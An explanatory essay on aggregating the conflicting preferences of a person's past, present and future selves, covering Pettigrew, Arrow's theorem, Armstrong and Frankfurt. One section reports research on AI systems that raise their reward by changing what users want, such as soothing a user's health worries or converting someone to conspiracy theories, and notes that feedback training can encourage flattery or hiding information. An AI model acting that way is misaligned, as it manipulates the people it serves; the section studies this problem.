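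Suppose a careers office knows that Aneri tends to leave forms as she finds them. If the office ticks the box for the police, she will become someone who is glad to be a police officer. If it ticks the box for conservation, she will be glad of that instead. Both nudges pass the test because she will be glad of either, so the office can't use the test to choose between them. Neither nudge would pass for Cheragh, who will regret whatever she does. A very harmful influence could also pass easily. Harman imagines a drug that leads her to make terrible choices but leaves her delighted that she took it. Paul and Sunstein themselves discussed the problem in a 2019 article on preferences that an intervention produces.

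A stricter test is whether the person would prefer the result whichever way the office had set the default. A worker passes it if she would be glad to have been enrolled in a pension and would have been sorry to be left out. Bykvist gave up this principle, but his counterexamples depend on a choice that changes how the person feels about her whole life, which a pension form rarely does. The test is therefore a reasonable check on small nudges, but it fails for large ones, where a check is most needed.

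### An AI that changes what people want

An AI assistant that talks to Aneri every day has much more power over her than an office that fills in a form once, and it may get a better score by using that power. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

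Carroll and colleagues adapt the standard mathematical model of an AI that acts step by step, in which each action changes the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores each step. They add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It determines how she scores a step, and the AI's actions can change it. If no plan is best by the standards of every θ the AI could bring about, the designer has to decide which θ's standards to use. Including θ in the description of the outcomes doesn't settle that, just as adding Anna's age didn't settle where she should live.

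Bob is their main example. At each step an AI can expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob wants it never to expose him, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob wants it always to do so. Suppose the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time,

*r*(θ₀, 0) + *r*(θ₁, 1) + *r*(θ₂, 2) + …,

where *r*(θₜ, *t*) is his score for step *t* in the state of mind he is then in. The first exposure costs 100 points, because the original Bob hates it. Each later one earns 100, because the converted Bob enjoys it. After two steps the AI has broken even, and from the third step onwards it is ahead. This is Bykvist's rule applied moment by moment, without his restriction to autonomous preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences. If the AI can please the changed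 person more per step, on average, than it could ever please the original, changing her is the best plan over a long enough period.

One remedy is to judge everything by the person's original preferences, which is close to Armstrong's snapshot at a time *t*. But if the AI meets Bob after his conversion, it will treat his converted preferences as the original ones, so it will work to keep him converted and will convert him again if he recovers. This method can also lead the AI to change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step of that life at −10.

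They compare eight objectives in all. The names are theirs.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self, about its own moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | The last self, about everything | Converting Bob pays off even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The first self, about everything | The AI preserves bad preferences, or makes Derek miserable |
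| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | The AI ignores improvements it could help with, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self, but the AI must leave the course of her preferences as it would have been | The AI can often do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, about the next step only | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases at first and then disappoints |
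| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly, and the AI may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every self the AI could bring about | The AI can often do nothing at all |

Some existing systems resemble the objectives at the top of the table. A recommender system that learns from clicks as they happen is close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare answers after reading them, then train the system to produce the ones they prefer. This is close to final reward, and it can encourage the system to flatter people or hide information. Carroll and colleagues say these matches depend on simplifications. Armstrong's 2018 design, which considers only opinions the person would form without undue influence from the AI, is closest to natural shifts reward.

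The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. An AI may follow a plan only if every self it could bring about expects to do at least as well under that plan as if the AI did nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one for which no other passing plan would be better for one self without being worse for another. An AI could probably teach Bob to type faster, since both Bobs would welcome that. It couldn't teach him to check his sources if the converted Bob would object. The condition is stricter than it needs to be because it gives a veto even to selves that only manipulation would produce. A builder could deny those selves a veto, but would first have to decide what counts as manipulation.

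Carroll and colleagues show that the scores alone aren't enough to judge whether an influence is acceptable, because the same scores can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose the AI takes Bob to the opera. He hates the first evening and loses 100 points, but he loves every evening after that. Most people would forgive the AI, though the scores are the same as before.

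The examples are deliberately small, and they assume that the AI knows exactly how each action will change the person, which real systems would have to estimate. They are still enough to show that each objective can fail, even with perfect knowledge.

### Which changes are legitimate

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the claim that AI systems will shape preferences whatever their designers intend. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it, and they prefer to limit how an AI may change people. In their framework, the AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

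- **Inner coherence.** It must not cause too much conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far, or too fast, from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It must not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
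- **Empowerment.** The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement is the same test as later approval, and Bob would pass it after his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore need their other constraints to rule out his conversion. Epistemic integrity probably would, since conspiracy theories are mostly false, but it wouldn't rule out an AI making Aneri more conformist without telling her anything untrue.

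Kanwal and Tran's framework limits how far an AI can shift a person's preferences from a baseline, whether the change is good or bad. The baseline can vary, so an AI tutor could have as much influence as a good human teacher. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. Their formula compares a person's average preferences with and without the AI, so opposite changes can cancel out. If an AI were equally likely to make Anna devout or scornful of religion, her average attitude could stay the same, and the formula would register no influence. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes could fix this. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, leaving others to choose the distances, the limits and the baseline, and have not tested it on people.

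The more promising constraints limit how a preference may change, whatever the new preference is. A builder could ask whether Anna knew that the AI was influencing her, whether she learned anything false, and whether she could have stopped. The opera evenings pass if Bob knew what they were for and was free to leave. The programme in Andhra Pradesh also passes, since the women learned true things about their situation and could ignore what they heard. An AI that soothes Alice's worries to raise its score fails, even if every reassuring fact it mentions is correct, because she doesn't know why she is hearing it. These questions won't settle every case. Children can't consent to much of their upbringing, and someone who joins the police may then be unable to resist her colleagues' outlook.

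The legitimacy of a new preference also doesn't justify causing it. Deborah's love for her child would involve no deception or mistake, and an AI that served her after the birth should respect it. But before she conceives, the fact that she would love the child is no reason to choose the one who will get cancer. So a builder might want an AI that follows Anna's new preferences once she has legitimately formed them, but gains nothing by causing them. An AI that maximises one total over time won't behave like that by default, because it can raise the total by changing her preferences. The builder could subtract what the AI gains this way, but calculating that amount requires knowing what Anna would have come to want without the AI's influence.

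## Weighing and adding conflicting preferences

When Anna's selves disagree about the same outcomes, a builder who doesn't want one self to decide alone has to combine their preferences. Rankings are the least demanding place to start, because the builder only needs to know which options each self prefers, not how strongly.

### Combining rankings

Suppose Anna can live abroad (A), in the capital (B) or near her parents (C), and three of her selves rank these places as follows.

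| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at twenty | A | B | C |
| Anna at thirty | B | C | A |
| Anna at sixty | C | A | B |

The builder could let the majority decide each pair. At twenty and at sixty, Anna prefers A to B. At twenty and at thirty she prefers B to C, and at thirty and at sixty she prefers C to A. The majority ranking is therefore circular, so no utility function can represent it. Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on which pair is compared first. If the builder compares A with B and then the winner with C, Anna ends up near her parents (C). Starting with B and C sends her abroad (A), and starting with C and A sends her to the capital (B).

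The Marquis de Condorcet described circles of this kind in the eighteenth century. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of selves, and the builder wants a method that turns any combination of their rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. Arrow's theorem implies that no such method meets all three of these conditions:

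- **Weak Pareto.** If every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- **No dictator.** There is no self whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of two options depends only on how each self orders those two.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes the theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's discovery, because any method that meets these conditions produces a circle for some combination of rankings.

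A country that gave up the ban on dictators would be unjust, but serious philosophers accept dictatorship within one person, since the present-only rule makes the present self a dictator. Pettigrew keeps the ban. He argues that any dictator would stop Aneri from weighing how well conservation work suits her present values against how well police work would suit her later ones. That is a reason to want a compromise, but a weaker one than citizens have, because she is the only person who has to live under the dictator's choice.

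Independence is also easier to give up when the rankings all belong to one person. Voting theorists like it partly because people can gain by lying about their rankings under methods that violate it. Anna's selves don't cast votes, and the builder tries to find out what each of them really prefers. Pettigrew mentions that a self might still cheat by changing her real preferences. Someone who mildly likes the idea of being a librarian, but would rather join the police, could train herself to hate libraries to shift the combined ranking towards the police. He doubts that people can do this reliably, and gives the possibility little weight.

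The other options are also worth looking at because they give a hint of how strong a preference is. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes a planner choosing between x and y for five children, four of whom prefer x. The planner then sees how the children rank four further options that aren't available, and learns from this that x is only slightly better for the four and much worse for the fifth. The planner should now switch to y, but independence rules out that switch.

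The Borda count uses this kind of information. With three options, each self gives 3 points to its favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, and the builder adds up the points. Anna's three places get 6 points each, so the circle becomes a tie.

Pettigrew shows that the count violates independence, using an example of two people choosing among five careers. Each has a present self who would rather be a police officer than a librarian and two equally likely future selves who would rather be a librarian. Independence requires both people to rank these two careers in the same order. But one person's present self ranks librarian second, and the other's ranks it last. The count puts librarian ahead for the first person, with an average of 4.5 points to 4.25, and police officer ahead for the second, with 3.5 to 2.25. This difference seems right, since someone who ranks librarian last probably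 dislikes it more.

However, the number of places between two options is a poor measure of how strong a preference is, and the builder can change it by accident. Suppose Anna at twenty prefers living abroad to living near her parents, and Anna at forty prefers the reverse. With only these two options, the Borda count is a tie. The builder then adds a third option, living abroad in a slightly worse flat, which both selves rank just below living abroad in the better one. Living abroad in the better flat now gets 3 + 2 = 5 points and living near her parents gets 1 + 3 = 4, so adding an option that neither self ranks first has broken the tie in favour of living abroad.

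Arrow's theorem also assumes that the method must work for every possible combination of rankings. One person's selves may be alike enough to make this unnecessary. If each self had a favourite distance from her parents and liked places less the further they were from that distance, majority voting among the three would never produce a cycle. In the table, only Anna at sixty breaks this pattern, because she ranks the middle distance last. But a procedure that has to work for anybody will eventually be applied to someone like Anna.

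Another approach is to leave some options unranked. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* notes that economists sometimes do this when they judge the welfare of people who plan one thing and do another. Under the Pareto criterion, they rank one option above another only if all the person's selves agree. Anna plans to eat fruit but prefers chocolate when the time comes, so the criterion doesn't rank the two. Economists also use long-run utility, which does rank them. It adopts the planner's preferences by removing the extra weight that people give to the present. In the earlier example, this makes fruit worth 25 + 200 = 225 and chocolate 100 + 100 = 200.

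Any method based on rankings alone has the deeper fault of ignoring how strongly each member prefers one option to another, which Pettigrew illustrates with two groups of three. In the first group, the members value option a at 10, 4 and 7 and option b at 1, 5 and 3. In the second, they value a at 5, 1 and 6 and b at 4, 10 and 4. Two of the three members prefer a in both groups, so such a method must treat the groups alike. But the first group values a more on average, at 7 against 3 for b, while the second values b more, at 6 against 4 for a. If the builder has numbers like these, it would be wasteful to ignore them.

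### The weighted average

Pettigrew's own rule is the weighted sum he applied to Fernando and Aneri, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the first two rows of this table show how much Anna values the three places at age twenty and at age forty.

| | Abroad (A) | Capital (B) | Near parents (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at twenty | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Anna at forty | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Equal weights | 5 | 7 | 5 |
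| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Equal weights, with the older self's scale multiplied by ten | 5 | 38.5 | 50 |

With equal weights, Anna should live in the capital, which is neither self's favourite. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, she should go abroad. If the builder doesn't change the scales, the capital scores 7 whatever the weights are, so one self gets its favourite only if its weight is above 0.7. In the last row, the weights are still equal and the older self's preferences are the same, but Anna should now live near her parents.

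When Anna doesn't know how things will turn out, the rule becomes

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *a*) × [*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *s*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*, *s*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*a*, *s*)].

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a way the world might be, and *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability Anna now gives to *s* if she chooses *a*. *U*₁ to *Uₙ* are the utility functions of her selves and *w*₁ to *wₙ* are their weights. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she will find no work in the capital, and that both selves would then value living there at only 3. The capital is then worth ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 6, which is still more than 5. Pettigrew also allows the weights to vary with *s*, and different choices may bring different selves into existence.

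The formula combines the selves' values but uses only Anna's present beliefs. Pettigrew's reason is that all of Anna's selves want their beliefs to be true. If she forms her present beliefs carefully, taking into account what she knows about her other selves' evidence, those selves can't complain when she relies on her present beliefs. But a self could complain if she ignored its values, because the selves don't share an aim that would show whose values are correct.

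A simpler method would be to average the selves' overall evaluations of each option, which include their beliefs about what will happen. Pettigrew rejects this because people can agree on an evaluation for opposite reasons. In his example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, and both value staying at home at 0. Maura would enjoy a film about the president (3) and hate a modern political drama (−5). Noni's tastes are the reverse. Each is 75% sure that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 and wants to go. But averaging their utilities for each kind of film gives (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 in either case, so the combined utilities favour staying at home.

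Pettigrew's rule can therefore violate weak Pareto, the condition that looks hardest to question. He accepts this because the agreement between Maura and Noni is superficial. Whatever the film turns out to be, one of them will dislike it more than the other enjoys it. Anna and a later self could likewise agree on a plan only because they expected opposite things from it, and a builder who knew what each expected would be wrong to treat that as agreement.

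Averaging the evaluations may also fail to produce a single utility function. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when people differ in both beliefs and values, often no single set of probabilities and utilities can produce a combined ranking that respects all their shared preferences.

Pettigrew argues that the builder should take a weighted average, rather than the middle value or the product, because a combined function should be no further from the selves' own functions than it has to be. In the table, both Annas value the capital at 7, so a builder who gave it 3 could move closer to both of them by raising it to 7. Pettigrew generalises this by treating each self's utilities as a point in space and measuring distance in the ordinary way. For any function that isn't a weighted average of the selves' functions, some weighted average is closer to every one of them. A weighted average can't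 be improved in this way, because moving it closer to one self moves it away from another. The argument supports every set of weights equally, including a weight of 1 for Anna at twenty and 0 for Anna at forty. It also needs a common scale, since the distances are meaningless without one.

### When the description changes the answer

The film example raises a second problem, which Matthias Hild pointed out in 2001. If the builder describes the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", Maura and Noni each value it at 1, the average is 1, and they should go. If the builder distinguishes the two kinds of film, the average is −1 and they should stay at home. Only the level of detail in the description has changed. Hild showed that the recommendation can keep switching back and forth as the builder adds more detail.

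Pettigrew finds that his own rule has this defect, at least when a person is unsure how her evidence and values will develop. He responds by requiring the description to be detailed enough that adding more would not change any number given by a past, present or possible future self. If someone cared only about her own pleasure and pain, the description could leave out the number of stars in the universe and Mozart's height.

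This removes the contradiction, but it is hard to carry out. Anna at sixty may care about things that have never occurred to Anna at forty, and a builder can't include a detail without knowing that it will matter. In practice the builder will have to stop at a coarser description. A sensible check is then to add some of the missing details and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Comparing utilities between selves

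The last row of the table shows why the weights mean nothing until the builder has fixed the scales. Multiplying every number on the older Anna's scale by ten has the same effect as keeping the original scales and giving her ten times the younger Anna's weight. Equal weights are fair only if a one-point difference represents the same strength of desire in both selves.

Pettigrew believes that desires have real strengths, which we can recognise by their effects. The more strongly Anna wants to live abroad, the more disappointed she will be if she can't, and the bigger the risks she will take to get there. But her choices between lotteries don't show how strong one self's desires are compared with another's, so the builder needs more than those choices to compare them.

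The simplest proposal, the zero-one rule, gives every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. In our example, the capital then wins, however large the older self's original scale was. Pettigrew objects that the rule makes a person's utilities depend on her imagination. He describes Michael, who keeps imagining worse outcomes. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and takes the value 0, which raises the value of other outcomes, including a lemon ice cream, even though Michael doesn't want the ice cream any more than he did before.

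The effect could also determine where Anna lives. Suppose that at forty she imagines an impossible paradise that she would value at 100 but that doesn't appeal to her younger self. Her older self's values for the three places shrink to 0, 0.07 and 0.1, while her younger self's remain 1, 0.7 and 0. With equal weights, living abroad now wins, because imagining the paradise has reduced her older self's influence. The rule also assumes that every self cares equally about getting its best outcome instead of its worst, so it can't represent someone who was passionate at twenty and is easygoing at forty.

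John Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare people's preferences. If Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well, she can ask herself whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another, and her answers put both friends' preferences on one scale. She could try the same with her own selves at different times. Pettigrew doubts that this works in the cases that matter most. Someone without children would have to judge whether it is worse to lose her job now or to be a parent whose child has lost a job, and she may not be able to imagine the second situation well enough.

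The fixed-points proposal comes from Jacob Ross's work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. It uses two outcomes, each with the same value under both sets of preferences, to line up their scales, much as we could line up two thermometers using freezing and boiling water. Aneri's career may change how much she values conformity, but it presumably won't change how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, so the two flavors could serve as the fixed points.

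The difficulty is that a full outcome includes her career as well as her dessert. If police work makes her value being a police officer more, she will value "chocolate ice cream and a police career" more than before, and "chocolate ice cream and a conservation career" less. Only the difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla stays the same. That difference fixes the size of a unit on both scales, but not where zero lies.

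The unit is often enough. If the same two selves will exist whatever Anna chooses, adding 5 to everything on one self's scale raises every option's total by 5 and leaves their order unchanged. The unit isn't enough when the choice determines which selves will exist. With Aneri's earlier numbers, conservation beat the police by 6 + 6 = 12 to 3 + 7 = 10. Adding 5 to everything on the scale of the police officer she might become doesn't change that self's preferences. But it raises only the police total, because the officer exists only if Aneri joins, so the police now win by 15 to 12.

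In Pettigrew's solution, matching intervals, a person compares a change in how much she values something with a difference in value she already knows. Suppose Aneri originally valued a police career with vanilla ice cream at 2 and the same career with chocolate at 3. She might judge that, since joining, her liking for the police career with chocolate has grown by exactly as much as she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla. Her new value for it is then 3 + 1 = 4 on the old scale. A similar judgement about one other outcome gives a second point, and two points fix both the zero and the unit.

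This is the best of the proposals, because it relies on comparisons that people do sometimes make, such as "I mind this now about as much as I used to mind that." But if Aneri makes the comparison after joining, she has to remember how strongly she used to feel, and if she makes it beforehand, she has to predict how she will feel, which her present tastes may distort. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such judgements, but offers no evidence of how accurate the judgements are.

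The builder may not need much accuracy. Suppose we keep equal weights in Anna's case and multiply the older self's scale by *k*. Living abroad then scores 5, the capital scores 3.5 + 3.5*k*, and living near her parents scores 5*k*. The capital wins whenever *k* is between 3/7 and 7/3, so the builder needs to know only that neither self's units are more than about 2.3 times the size of the other's. If the capital were worth 5.5 to each self instead of 7, the range would shrink to between roughly 0.8 and 1.2, and a small error could change the answer.

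### Armstrong's sum

Armstrong also adds up weighted preferences, but mostly those that one person has at about the same time. His procedure groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to outcomes the person wasn't thinking about. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Before adding the preferences, it puts them on a common scale and gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations, which people know little about.

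One reader doubted the second step, because someone may value pleasant conscious experience without any idea how to tell which physical systems are conscious, and it is unclear how a computer could extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, but he was not sure that the preferences had to cover every outcome before they could be combined.

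How the builder groups preferences affects the sum, because each one listed separately is counted separately. If the builder lists Anna's wish to be slim as three separate wishes, to look good, to fit into her old clothes and to please her doctor, it may get three times the influence it should. But her doctor's approval might also matter to her for its own sake. The builder therefore has to decide which wishes are versions of the same one before weighing them.

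Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the sum without any special rule. Suppose Anna likes bacon and also wants to be slim, and the strength of each wish gives these scores:

| Portions of bacon a week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for bacon | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Wish to be slim | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sum with bacon counted double | 10 | 21 | 23 | 20 |

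Adding the two wishes gives one portion a week, or two if the wish for bacon gets double weight. Since Anna holds both wishes now, how much of one she would give up for the other can determine their relative weights.

The compromise appears because the first portion gives her most of the pleasure and does little harm. Suppose instead that one portion gives her little pleasure and undoes half the benefit of her diet, so that the scores for zero to three portions are 0, 2, 5 and 10 for bacon and 10, 5, 2 and 0 for slimness. The sums are then 10, 7, 7 and 10. No choice of weights would give one or two portions the highest total, and a tiny change in the weights can take her from no bacon to three portions. Armstrong's claim is therefore true of many everyday conflicts, but it doesn't hold for sums in general.

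He argues that preferences are rarely completely opposed. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent games online. The games are a new option that satisfies both sides of his character fairly well. An AI that is good at thinking of such options would make many conflicts milder, though it couldn't let Anna live in two countries at once.

Armstrong also relies on the sum for safety. If the procedure extended Anna's preferences about pain and autonomy in a way that favoured killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would also be in the sum and would count against that outcome. This gives some protection, but enough small gains can still outweigh one large loss in a sum.

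For preferences about a person's own identity, he suggests a smoothed minimum as an alternative to addition. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is a preference of this kind, whereas wanting some human to understand them is a preference about the world. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile than others. A minimum scores an outcome by whichever preference it satisfies least, so it protects each part of someone's identity from being traded away. The smoothed version gives nearly the same score but changes gradually and still gives a little credit for the other preferences. One common formula for two preferences with scores *x* and *y* is

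−ln(e^(−*x*) + e^(−*y*)).

Suppose Anna wants to be both honest and adventurous. One life scores 10 for honesty and 0 for adventure, and another scores 5 and 4. Addition favours the first life by 10 to 9. The smoothed minimum gives the first life about 0 and the second about 3.7, so she should choose the second, more balanced life.

The zero of each scale therefore matters even when only one self is involved. If the builder adds 10 to both adventure scores, the first life scores 10 for honesty and 10 for adventure, and the second scores 5 and 14. Their sums still differ by 1, but the smoothed minimum now favours the first life by about 9.3 to 5. So the builder needs to know which levels of honesty and adventure count as equal, as well as how much of one Anna would exchange for the other. Armstrong thinks that Anna's own exchange rate should ultimately decide how to combine her preferences,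 which might make a separate rule for identity unnecessary.

### Weights that depend on the option

So far, each self or preference has had the same weight whichever option the builder was scoring, but there can be reasons to vary it. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study this problem for moral theories instead of selves. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either a room of scarce insulin that many patients may need or a room with an unconscious patient, but not both. It has little time to calculate, so its forecast of how long the blockade will last may be badly wrong, and a theory that relies on such forecasts deserves less trust than usual.

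Szabo and Modgil represent this by giving each theory a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each action. One of their methods multiplies each theory's original weight by its score, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if two theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and have reliability scores of 0.1 and 1 for some action, their weights for that action become about 0.13 and 0.87.

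They prove that weighted averages with weights like these can violate weak Pareto. In their example, under act utilitarianism the robot should calculate the consequences of each action, while under two-level utilitarianism it should follow rules in ordinary situations and calculate only in unusual ones.

| | Insulin room: weight | Insulin room: score | Patient's room: weight | Patient's room: score |
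|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories score the insulin room higher than the patient's room, but the patient's room has the higher weighted average. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, men had a higher admission rate than women overall, but women had the higher rate in most of the largest departments. A larger share of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, two-level utilitarianism scores both rooms higher than the other theory does, and it has more weight for the patient's room than for the insulin room.

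They conclude that methods which ignore context are too limited, and that the violation need not be a fault. The numbers don't support that conclusion very well. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves its preference for the insulin room just as strong. But the insulin room then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 and the patient's room averages 0, so the violation disappears. The result depends on where each theory's zero is set, and the example gives no reason to choose one zero over another. If a forecast about one room is unreliable, the builder could correct the forecast without changing the weights.

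The same thing can happen with Pettigrew's rule when a future self's weight depends on how close its values are to the present ones. A career that preserves Aneri's values would then give her future self more weight than a career that changes them. If that future self tends to use high numbers, the first career could get the higher combined score for that reason alone, even if every self would score the other career higher. A builder who lets weights depend on the choice therefore has to set the zero point of each utility scale with particular care.

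### How much the rule decides

Pettigrew wants his theory to help people make hard decisions. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that it gives little guidance, because the rule itself requires only that the weights sum to 1. Fernando can justify joining the charity scheme with one set of weights and refusing with another. Pettigrew also advises people on choosing weights, for example by favouring selves whose values are closer to their present values, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires anyone to follow this advice.

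Burri tests that advice on Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She would now like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give the money to charity. If she favours her nearer self, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for her to give more weight to her retired self, whose values seem morally better. Pettigrew's framework allows either weighting, so it doesn't settle what Fernanda should do.

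Burri gives the rule a smaller role, as a check on decisions that people reach in other ways. If no weights would select an option, that is a reason to reconsider choosing it. In Anna's case, if the capital were worth 4 to each self instead of 7, no weights would select it, because whatever the weights, either living abroad or living near her parents would score at least 5. Someone who still recommended the capital would have to be relying on something besides the two selves' utilities, perhaps a wish to treat the selves equally.

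Fernanda may have her own view about which of her selves deserves more weight. She might like portraits and wish she were more generous. In his 2021 review of the book, David Strohmaier suggests that readers may want more on these higher-order utilities, which get only three pages of their own, though Pettigrew returns to them when he discusses how to set the weights.

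## Meta-preferences as a way to settle conflicts

Fernanda's wish to be more generous is a meta-preference. When a person has a view about which of her conflicting preferences should take priority, a builder could follow that view instead of choosing the weights for her.

### Wanting to want something else

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction. The addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain. He also has a second-order desire, because he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that something other than himself has moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", an addict who has the same first-order desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Both men might take the drug equally often, so an observer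 couldn't tell from their behaviour which of them is unwilling.

Frankfurt also describes a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he knew what a craving felt like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Giving the drug extra weight in his utility function because he wants to want it would be a serious mistake.

Richard Jeffrey showed in *Preference among Preferences* (1974) that such attitudes fit into decision theory. In his version of the theory, people rank propositions, and "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition that a person can rank. A smoker may prefer smoking (*S*) to abstaining (*A*), but prefer having the opposite preference. If ≻ means "preferred to", then

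*S* ≻ *A*, but (*A* ≻ *S*) ≻ (*S* ≻ *A*).

The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because the first is about smoking and the second is about the smoker's tastes.

The economist Amartya Sen went further in *Rational Fools* (1977) and proposed that people can rank rankings of options. Someone might put the ranking her morality recommends above the one she acts on, and the one she acts on above the one that serves only her own interests. Sen expected these rankings of rankings to be incomplete. Even three options have six possible rankings, and Anna probably has an opinion about only a few of them.

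It isn't obvious how a builder should identify a meta-preference. In a short 2020 talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner lists several things that a smoker's wish to quit could mean. She might accept a pill that removed the craving. She might feel and talk about quitting in certain ways. Or, if someone were training a powerful AI on her preferences, she might try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking as something she really wanted. A smoker could talk about quitting for years and still refuse the pill. The last test is the most useful for a builder because it directly concerns how much her preference for smoking should count.

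### Whether the higher preference should win

The case for letting meta-preferences decide begins with the unwilling addict, whose craving for a drug is stronger than his wish to refrain. A utility function that ranked the drug first would seem to misrepresent him, so it seems the function should represent what a person stands for and not just their strongest desire. If meta-preferences express what a person stands for, the builder should follow them whenever that person's other preferences conflict.

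Gary Watson attacked the last premise in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds another competing desire. The addict might be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and not care which of them wins. If a third-order desire is supposed to give the second-order one its authority, we can ask what gives the third-order desire its authority, and so on without end.

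Frankfurt said that a person can end this regress by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Watson replied that if identification is enough to end it, a person could identify with a first-order desire directly, and the higher levels would be unnecessary. In 1987 Frankfurt compared the decision to stop with checking a sum, where someone who has checked her arithmetic and expects further checks to give the same answer can reasonably stop. That explains why stopping need not be arbitrary, but a sum has a correct answer. If Armstrong is right that there is no finished utility function inside a person, there is no comparable fact that could make a settled meta-preference correct.

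Watson himself thought we should distinguish what a person values from what merely motivates her. He imagines a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing worthwhile in hitting the man, so he can know that he shouldn't act on the urge without having a desire about it. On this view, Anna's wish to lose weight might deserve priority because she thinks health is worth having, even if she has never thought about her desires. A meta-preference that came only from snobbery would not deserve priority.

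Pettigrew tests a more exact version of the idea, which he calls the Utility of Utility Solution. It is close to a proposal by Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person's first-order utilities measure how much she values different ways the world might be. Her second-order utilities measure how much she values having different sets of first-order utilities. Under Pettigrew's version, she should defer to her second-order utilities when her values might change.

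His character Giang values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and discusses, and sees no value in frivolity. He knows he could join in when his friends are joking, and that he might enjoy it, but he thinks there are more serious things to talk about. Still, he wishes he valued seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. He expects that spending more time with Gail would move his values towards hers.

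Pettigrew mentions two forms of the rule. In one, Giang acts to bring his first-order utilities into line with the ones he would like to have, so he sees more of Gail. In the other, he scores each option under each set of first-order utilities he could have, and weights each set by how much he values having it. The following numbers are only illustrative.

| | A month of serious evenings | A month with some frivolous evenings | How much he values having these values |
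|---|---|---|---|
| Giang's present values | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Values like Gail's | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The weights in the last column, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.2 and 0.8. The serious month scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 and the mixed month scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6, so he should have some frivolous evenings.

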